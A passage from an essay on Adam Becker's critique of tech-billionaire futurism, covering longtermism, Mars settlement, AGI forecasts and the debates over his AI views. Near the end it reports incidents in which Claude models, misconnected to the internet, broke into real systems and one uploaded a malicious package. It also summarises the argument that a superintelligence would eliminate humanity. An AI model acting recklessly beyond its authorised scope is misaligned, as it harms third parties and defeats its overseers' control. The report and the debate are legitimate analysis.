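The more serious weakness is that the calculation refutes endless growth but reveals little about the next few decades, and Kurzweil needs his trend to last only until 2045. Becker's case against him relies on the history of Moore's law, the regular doubling in the power of computer chips. He said on StarTalk that it was never a law of nature. Chip companies decided to keep up the pace and had to spend more and more to do it. He considers the trend over because a silicon transistor cannot be smaller than a silicon atom. According to TWiT's *Mars, AI,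 and Tech Billionaires*, he also calls Kurzweil's longer trend, which runs back to the beginning of the universe, largely an illusion.

Becker is right that a business plan is not a law of physics. But in the same conversation he agreed that computers now become more powerful because companies add chips. AI can improve that way, or through better training methods, long after transistors stop shrinking, so we can't use the end of one exponential trend to predict when the next will stop.

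### Minds and machines

On StarTalk, Becker said that intelligence is "not one number". Thiel once argued that string theorists should have to work on AI or longevity instead, and Becker replied that a brilliant string theorist might be no good at either. He also told Riley about a dinner with people who work on AI, where everyone discussed how soon AGI would arrive and nobody had a definition of it.

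This is a good objection to the idea of an intelligence dial that a machine turns up by itself, but it is weaker against the singularity itself, because a machine could improve at many separate abilities and a runaway would need only the ability to do AI research. Becker went further with Hendrix, saying that general intelligence is not a thing and that the concept has a long and racist history. The history is real, but it does not refute psychologists' repeated finding that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He was more careful with Riley, saying that trying to build a machine that can do everything humans do is worthwhile, but that he objects to naive ideas of what such a machine would be.

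Becker thinks that achieving immortality by uploading a human mind to a computer is probably impossible. Nobody knows which features of a brain a copy would have to preserve, and mainstream scientists think that freezing damages brain tissue irreversibly, which undermines the case for cryonics. He also objects on philosophical grounds. At Harvard, he said that tech futurists treat the body as a container for the mind, but "our bodies are not like space suits"; people are their bodies. The gaps in neuroscience are a sound reason to distrust anyone who predicts a date for uploading, but they don't prove that it can never work, and Becker claims only that it probably can't.

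### Sums about future people

Becker objects that longtermism bases decisions on guesses about tiny probabilities. As an invented example, suppose that $10^{16}$ people could live in the future. A project that cuts the risk of extinction by one part in a trillion would then save 10,000 lives on average, more than a health programme that is certain to save 1,000. If the true cut is one part in a hundred trillion, the project would save only 100, and the health programme would be better. No evidence could show which of those two reductions in risk is the right one.

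Becker draws on the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell for a related complaint, that surveys of AI risk use unrepresentative samples and don't define the event whose probability respondents are estimating. Another argument comes from the philosopher David Thorstad. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in six. If the risk stayed that high, humanity's chance of surviving fifty centuries would be about 1 in 9,000, and the vast future population that longtermist calculations depend on would almost certainly never exist. The longtermist argument therefore requires the risk to fall close to zero soon and stay there, and Thorstad sees no good evidence that it will.

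These are serious problems for arguments that multiply tiny probabilities by enormous populations, but much less so for Ord's estimate of one in six. If that estimate is anywhere near right, people now alive are in danger, and one can care about that without valuing the far future. No one can avoid estimates entirely, since Becker himself needs one to judge these futures too unlikely to plan for.

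The rest of his objection is moral and does not depend on physics. He rejects the total view, which holds that the best future is the one with the most wellbeing in total. That view leads to what philosophers call the Repugnant Conclusion, that an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller, happy one. He also regards filling the universe with people as a form of imperialism.

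### Mars as a refuge

Musk wants a million people on Mars by 2050, in a settlement that could survive if the rockets from Earth stopped coming. Becker replies that Mars lacks breathable air, a global magnetic field and a thick atmosphere to block radiation. Its soil contains toxic perchlorates, so settlers could not simply plant crops in it. Someone who fell ill there would need at least nine months to get home. On the podcast Computer Says Maybe, Becker argues that even the worst mass extinction in Earth's history left a planet more pleasant than Mars.

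Becker exaggerated some details on StarTalk. He said the radiation dose on the Martian surface is pretty much the same as in space, but NASA's Curiosity rover measured roughly a third of the dose it had received on the flight. He also said that the stranded astronaut in *The Martian* would be dead of cancer within a couple of years. A return mission with 500 days on the surface would expose an astronaut to about one sievert. That dose raises the lifetime risk of fatal cancer by around five percentage points, which is a serious risk for a worker but far from certain death.

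His conclusion does not depend on those details. Supporters of settlement can still reply that even an unpleasant second planet is useful because a disaster on Earth would not reach it. That reply works only if the settlement can make everything it needs, including medicines and computer chips, without help from Earth. Shelters on Earth would protect against many of the same disasters at a tiny fraction of the cost.

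### Climate and power

Becker told Hendrix that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has proposed tackling climate change by building a superintelligence and asking it for three things, and that Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, wants to use more energy now to reach AGI sooner. Becker thinks they misunderstand the problem, because people already have most of the technology they need, apart from ways to remove carbon from the air. In his view, people lack political agreement, which a superintelligence could supply only by taking over the world.

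Becker draws too sharp a line between technology and politics, since cheap solar panels have made climate policy easier to agree on. But he has a strong point about timing, because emissions from new data centres are certain and the machine that is supposed to make up for them does not exist.

Becker's argument is weaker when he says that MacAskill and Ord are out of step with mainstream scientific opinion on climate risk. Ord puts the existential risk from climate change this century at one in a thousand, but climate change could be very destructive and still fall well short of an existential catastrophe. Del Río Rodríguez also found that the book's note for the claim cites a philosopher's review of MacAskill. Becker's other objection is moral and doesn't depend on scientific opinion. He argues that once someone labels a threat existential, no lesser harm to people alive today can outweigh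 it.

Becker's claims about motive are the hardest to test. The Hachette Speakers Bureau promotes his talks with the line that Silicon Valley's obsessions "are about oligarchic power", and Becker told Hendrix that the billionaires never feel safe, however much they control. He introduced that remark as irresponsible psychoanalysis, which is a fair description. But he told Riley that Yudkowsky and Kurzweil sincerely believe what they say, and that Bezos probably does too, because he has talked about space colonies since high school. Their sincerity is compatible with Becker's argument, because a belief that flatters the rich can spread among them without anyone faking it. Such a belief could still be true, and Becker accepts that the scientific case has to stand on its own. He said that even if every billionaire were a fraud, somebody would have to explain why the ideas are wrong.

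The remedy Becker proposes at the end of *More Everything Forever* (2025) is a limit on how much wealth one person can have. He handed in his final edits two or three days before the American election of November 2024. One of the few changes he made afterwards was to a passage on JD Vance, by then vice president-elect, whom he describes as a disciple of the anti-democratic writer Curtis Yarvin. The book went on sale on 22 April 2025, three months into the new administration.

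## The dispute over his views on AI (April 2025 to December 2026)

Most reviewers liked *More Everything Forever*. Jennifer Szalai of The New York Times called it "smart and wonderfully readable", a line that Becker quotes on his website. The publisher's page lists it as a best book of the year at Science News, The Conversation and Scientific American, though Becker writes for Scientific American. Even the book's angriest critic agreed with much of what Becker wrote about technology billionaires, and the dispute has been about AI.

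### What reviewers valued

The political scientist Henry Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, recommended the book as a guide to AI as a myth. He noted that Becker says little about AI as a working technology, but this did not bother him, because the hopes and fears Becker describes are older than AI models and now influence governments. Farrell had gathered from off-the-record conversations that prominent people in the Biden administration expected AI to begin improving itself soon. He wrote that this expectation was the main reason the United States denied China the most advanced chips.

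Farrell is a little kinder to the believers than Becker. He compares them to the Calvinists in Max Weber's theory of capitalism, whose fear of damnation made them work and save. Fantasies about superintelligence may likewise have attracted money for research that otherwise looked too speculative. Farrell (2026) still called Becker's book a "great book" when he republished the review in his newsletter, in *What AI debates have to do with alchemy*.

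David Karpf, a friend of Becker's who studies politics, wrote in *Book Review* that he most admired the chapter on Kurzweil. Kurzweil lists milestones from the distant past to the present and finds that the gaps between them keep shrinking. Becker argues that this happens because people remember recent innovations in more detail than old ones. If someone lists milestones from 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago, each gap is a tenth of the one before. A person making the same kind of list in 1500 would have found the same pattern.

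In *What Happens to a Power Fantasy Deferred?*, the law scholar Rebecca Tushnet (2026) valued Becker's account of how claims about the far future justify spending on AI and energy now. She also highlighted his discussion of the idea that the universe is a computer simulation. Becker thinks this idea appeals to programmers because it would turn their skill into "expertise in everything".

The Atlantic's reviewer called *More Everything Forever* a "much-needed reality check", a phrase the publisher now uses to advertise the book. But in an extract on Book Marks, the reviewer also asks whether Becker occasionally goes too far, since many technologists are less blinkered than he suggests.

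### David Wood's objections

In July 2025 the futurist David Wood (2025) went much further in *The most dangerous book about AI ever written*. Wood had studied the philosophy of physics at Cambridge and expected to like Becker's work. He gave "three cheers" to the criticism of Musk, Bezos and Altman, who he thought overrate their abilities and underestimate the difficulty of living on other planets. But he considered Becker's dismissal of AI risk badly wrong, and he thought readers who enjoyed seeing billionaires mocked would accept it too.

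Wood accuses Becker of assuming that a superintelligence would have to copy the human brain. Developers instead build AI models by training a network on enormous amounts of data, and the network acquires abilities that nobody specified. Wood thinks a system becomes dangerous when it can observe, predict, plan an intervention and learn from the result, whether or not it thinks like a person.

Becker's argument about brains works against mind uploading, which requires copying a brain, but gives no reason to think that a capable machine needs to copy one. According to Science News' *Tech billionaires’ vision of an AI-dominated future is flawed — and dangerous*, he also expects language models to keep making things up until some AI understands how words relate to the concepts they represent. As an example, he says ChatGPT told him that people in Spain can see the Eiffel Tower. This argument is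 better than the one Wood attributes to him, but it concerns reliability, and an unreliable machine can still do harm.

Wood has a similar answer to Becker's point that intelligence is many abilities. He imagines chimpanzees reassuring one another that humans will never control them because humans do not beat them at everything. Becker also uses an animal story, which comes from the programmer Maciej Cegłowski and which Tushnet repeats. If Einstein's cat refused to get into its carrier, his intelligence would not help him, and he would have to use force.

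The cat is a poor example for Becker's side, because people do get cats into carriers and decide where they live. Cegłowski makes a better and wider point when he says that AI alarmists treat intelligence as a property of a single mind, although it is spread across a whole civilisation. People control cats with the help of houses, vets and factories that no single genius built, and an isolated program would have none of these. This becomes less reassuring as companies connect AI models to the internet and let them run other software.

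Wood thinks Becker's many pages on exponential growth address the wrong question. Wood cares only whether progress can reach the point where AIs help design better AIs, whatever the shape of the curve. He lists several ways progress could continue after ordinary chips stop improving, including specialised chips, new network designs and training data generated by other programs.

According to Science News, Becker's book warns that models trained on web pages full of chatbots' mistakes could collapse and produce nonsense. Researchers have produced this effect by repeatedly training models on their own unfiltered output. However, developers can choose and check their data, so collapse is a problem for them to manage and doesn't prove that progress must stop.

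Experts disagree about how to define AGI, when it will arrive and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. Wood's best point is his accusation that Becker treats this disagreement as a reason to relax. People who deny the dangers of climate change argue in the same way, and Becker has no patience with them.

Becker could reply that climate scientists can check their models against measured temperatures, while the surveys of AI risk that Mitchell criticised have no comparable check. That is a good reason to distrust any precise figure for the risk, but it doesn't make the risk small. Similarly, the range of possible values in Becker's own 2012 measurement included zero, but he did not report the answer as zero.

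Becker gives a more practical answer on his website, where he writes that the fear of a rogue AI takes away from work on problems like climate change. That would justify ignoring the risk if it were tiny, but he and Wood disagree about whether it is.

Wood also objects that Becker uses people's other mistakes to discredit them on AI, such as Musk's naivety about Mars and the offensive claims about race and intelligence made by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*. Musk's record on Mars is a fair reason to distrust his other forecasts, but Bostrom's remarks are irrelevant to whether people could control a superintelligence. The worry about AI doesn't depend on either man, and Wood points to the international group of experts that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, assembled to assess the risks.

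### The defence of effective altruism

Defenders of effective altruism have other complaints, mostly about the chapter on longtermism. They think Becker dwells on the movement's rich donors and says too little about the money it has sent to malaria charities and directly to poor families, or about the large share of their incomes that Ord and MacAskill give away. They also accuse him of attacking a crude utilitarianism in which a good enough end justifies anything, when most utilitarians believe people should nearly always follow ordinary moral rules.

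Both complaints matter for a fair portrait of the movement, but neither refutes Becker's case against longtermism. A passage Karpf quotes from the book is about priorities, in particular the conclusion that AI safety research is trillions of times more cost-effective than preventing malaria. A donor who acted on that conclusion would stop buying mosquito nets because of a guessed probability, without breaking any moral rule.

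Becker also uses an argument from the philosopher Brian Weatherson, whom Tushnet quotes at length. The Seven Years' War is about as far in the past as the year 2300 is in the future. It affected almost every country, and nobody can say whether it left them better or worse off overall. If people can't work that out from the historical record, they have little hope of knowing which choices today will make extinction after 2300 less likely.

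A longtermist can answer that extinction has a predictable long-run effect, since nobody would be left. That is a good answer for a danger in the next few years, but Weatherson's argument still undermines plans to keep humanity safe for thousands of years.

### The review of Yudkowsky and Soares

In September 2025 Becker reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, for The Atlantic under the title "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying".

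Yudkowsky had been pessimistic for years. In April 2022 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded, announced a new strategy of "death with dignity", ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, as Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who admires the book and writes as thezvi, set out its argument in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*:

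1. Developers may be able to build a superintelligence soon.
2. If they use anything like current techniques, it will in effect pursue some goal as far as it can, and the best way to achieve almost any goal would not keep humans alive. It would not need to hate them. People destroy many things that are merely in their way.
3. Once it exists, it will be too late to correct a mistake, so nobody should build it.

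Becker objected to the effect of such warnings. Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying* quotes his claim that people who predict destruction "serve the same interests" as people who expect superintelligence to solve every problem. According to the article, he regards most of the technology experts who invoke an AI apocalypse as grifters, and thinks the sincere ones encourage the enthusiasm they want to stop. He considers the book part of the same "fantasy of oversimplified technological salvation" that technology executives promote.

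By Farrell's account, rationalists and longtermists worried about the singularity founded OpenAI, and some of its staff later left to start Anthropic because they wanted to take the risk more seriously. Fear of AI has therefore helped create two of the leading AI companies. But Yudkowsky and Soares want everybody to stop, and a ban on making the product would not benefit a company that profits from talk of its power.

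Kelsey Piper's review of the same book for The Argument, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, contains the obvious reply. She wrote that when a book claims everybody is going to die, "the only question that matters" is whether the claim is correct. Becker accepts the same standard for his own book.

He came closer to meeting it in a recorded conversation with Karpf, *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*. Karpf summarized their complaints, saying the main problem was that Yudkowsky and Soares never properly define intelligence in the first part of the book. A vague definition does make it harder to say what a superintelligence could do. But the book's argument doesn't need a definition of intelligence, because it depends on whether a machine can outplan the people trying to stop it.

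The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models who shares many of Becker's doubts about the industry, took a position between the two sides. As Mowshowitz quotes him, Marcus rejects the claims that a superintelligence would inevitably try to eliminate humanity and that people could do nothing about it. But he agrees that rogue AI is possible, that nobody knows how to make machines reliably behave well, and that governments should worry more.

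### Becker's claims and the evidence of 2026

In April 2026 Becker discussed AI hype with Ed Zitron on the Better Offline episode *More, Everything, Forever With Adam Becker* (2026). They complained that AI tools often make more work for writers while giving them a false sense of productivity. They also predicted that the AI bubble would burst and provoke a backlash against the industry. They may be right about the bubble, but investors can lose money on a technology that works, as they did with the internet in the crash of 2000.

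METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, measures what models can do by their "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, in hours of skilled human work. The horizon was about one hour in March 2025, a month before Becker's book came out. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported a horizon of up to 27 hours for public models, on a new and harder set of tasks, and found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months.

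At that rate the horizon grows roughly tenfold in a year:

$$2^{12/3.6} \approx 10$$

Two more years of such growth would bring it to about 2,700 hours, more than a person works in a year. Becker is right that the trend must end at some point, but it could change the world even if it ends in 2028.

METR's result also weakens Becker's objection that nobody has defined intelligence, because METR's researchers measured progress without a definition. The result fits better with his view that intelligence is many abilities. The tasks are largely software, and a time horizon of 27 hours in programming is little evidence of ability in nursing or diplomacy. However, AI research is also largely software work, so runaway AI improvement would depend on this ability. Becker's worry about reliability is still partly justified, since a model fails half the time on tasks at its time horizon.

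The second piece of evidence bears on his dismissal of rogue AI. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents involving its Claude models. Anthropic had told the models that they were attacking simulated systems, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real ones. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they were doing.

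The incidents show that an AI needs neither malice nor a copied brain to cause harm its developers did not intend, which is the kind of danger Wood described. None of those models was a superintelligence, and the incidents do not show that one would kill everybody, but it is no longer reasonable to treat all fear of uncontrolled AI as science fiction.

Some sceptics have moved to a position that fits this evidence better. The computer scientist Cal Newport argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that OpenAI and Anthropic cannot create superintelligent AI, but that their attempts may be harmful anyway. Becker could take the same position and keep most of his book's argument.

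Most of his other claims are unaffected. Better AI does not change Mars's atmosphere or make guesses about the year 12,000 more reliable, and it has no bearing on whether longtermists value the right things. His concern about power becomes more urgent, because who owns a machine matters more when it can do several days of skilled work. In the Anthropic case, the company that made the models also investigated them and judged how serious the incidents were.

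### The podcast and the return to quantum physics

Becker has continued to examine the industry's physical plans. The producers of Computer Says Maybe promoted an episode with him by calling data centres in space "literally impossible". The difficulty is heat. Space is cold, but a vacuum has no air or water to carry heat away, so a data centre in orbit would have to radiate it. An ideal flat panel that radiates from both sides loses heat at the rate

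$$P = 2A\sigma T^4$$

where $A$ is the area of one side, $T$ is the temperature in kelvins and $\sigma$ is a constant, $5.67 \times 10^{-8}$ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. To get rid of one gigawatt, about what a very large data centre uses, at 300 kelvins (27 °C), the panel would need an area of about 1.1 square kilometres, and more if sunlight fell on it. This would be extremely expensive to launch, but no law of physics forbids it, and "impossible" is too strong.

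Wood had complained that Becker criticises other people's visions and offers only "very empty generalities" in their place. Becker admits in the book that he has no specific alternative. In a passage quoted by the NZ Herald, he advises readers to distrust anyone who claims to know "the one good path for humanity". His podcast, *Dreaming Against the Machine*, is partly an answer to this complaint, and each week he asks a guest what a realistic good future might look like.

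He has also gone back to writing about physics. His author page at Scientific American lists a feature, "Quantum computing is reaching its make-or-break moment", on whether quantum computers will change the world. According to Wood, he had already cautioned in *More Everything Forever* that quantum computers are not suited to every task and so offer no easy route to superintelligence.
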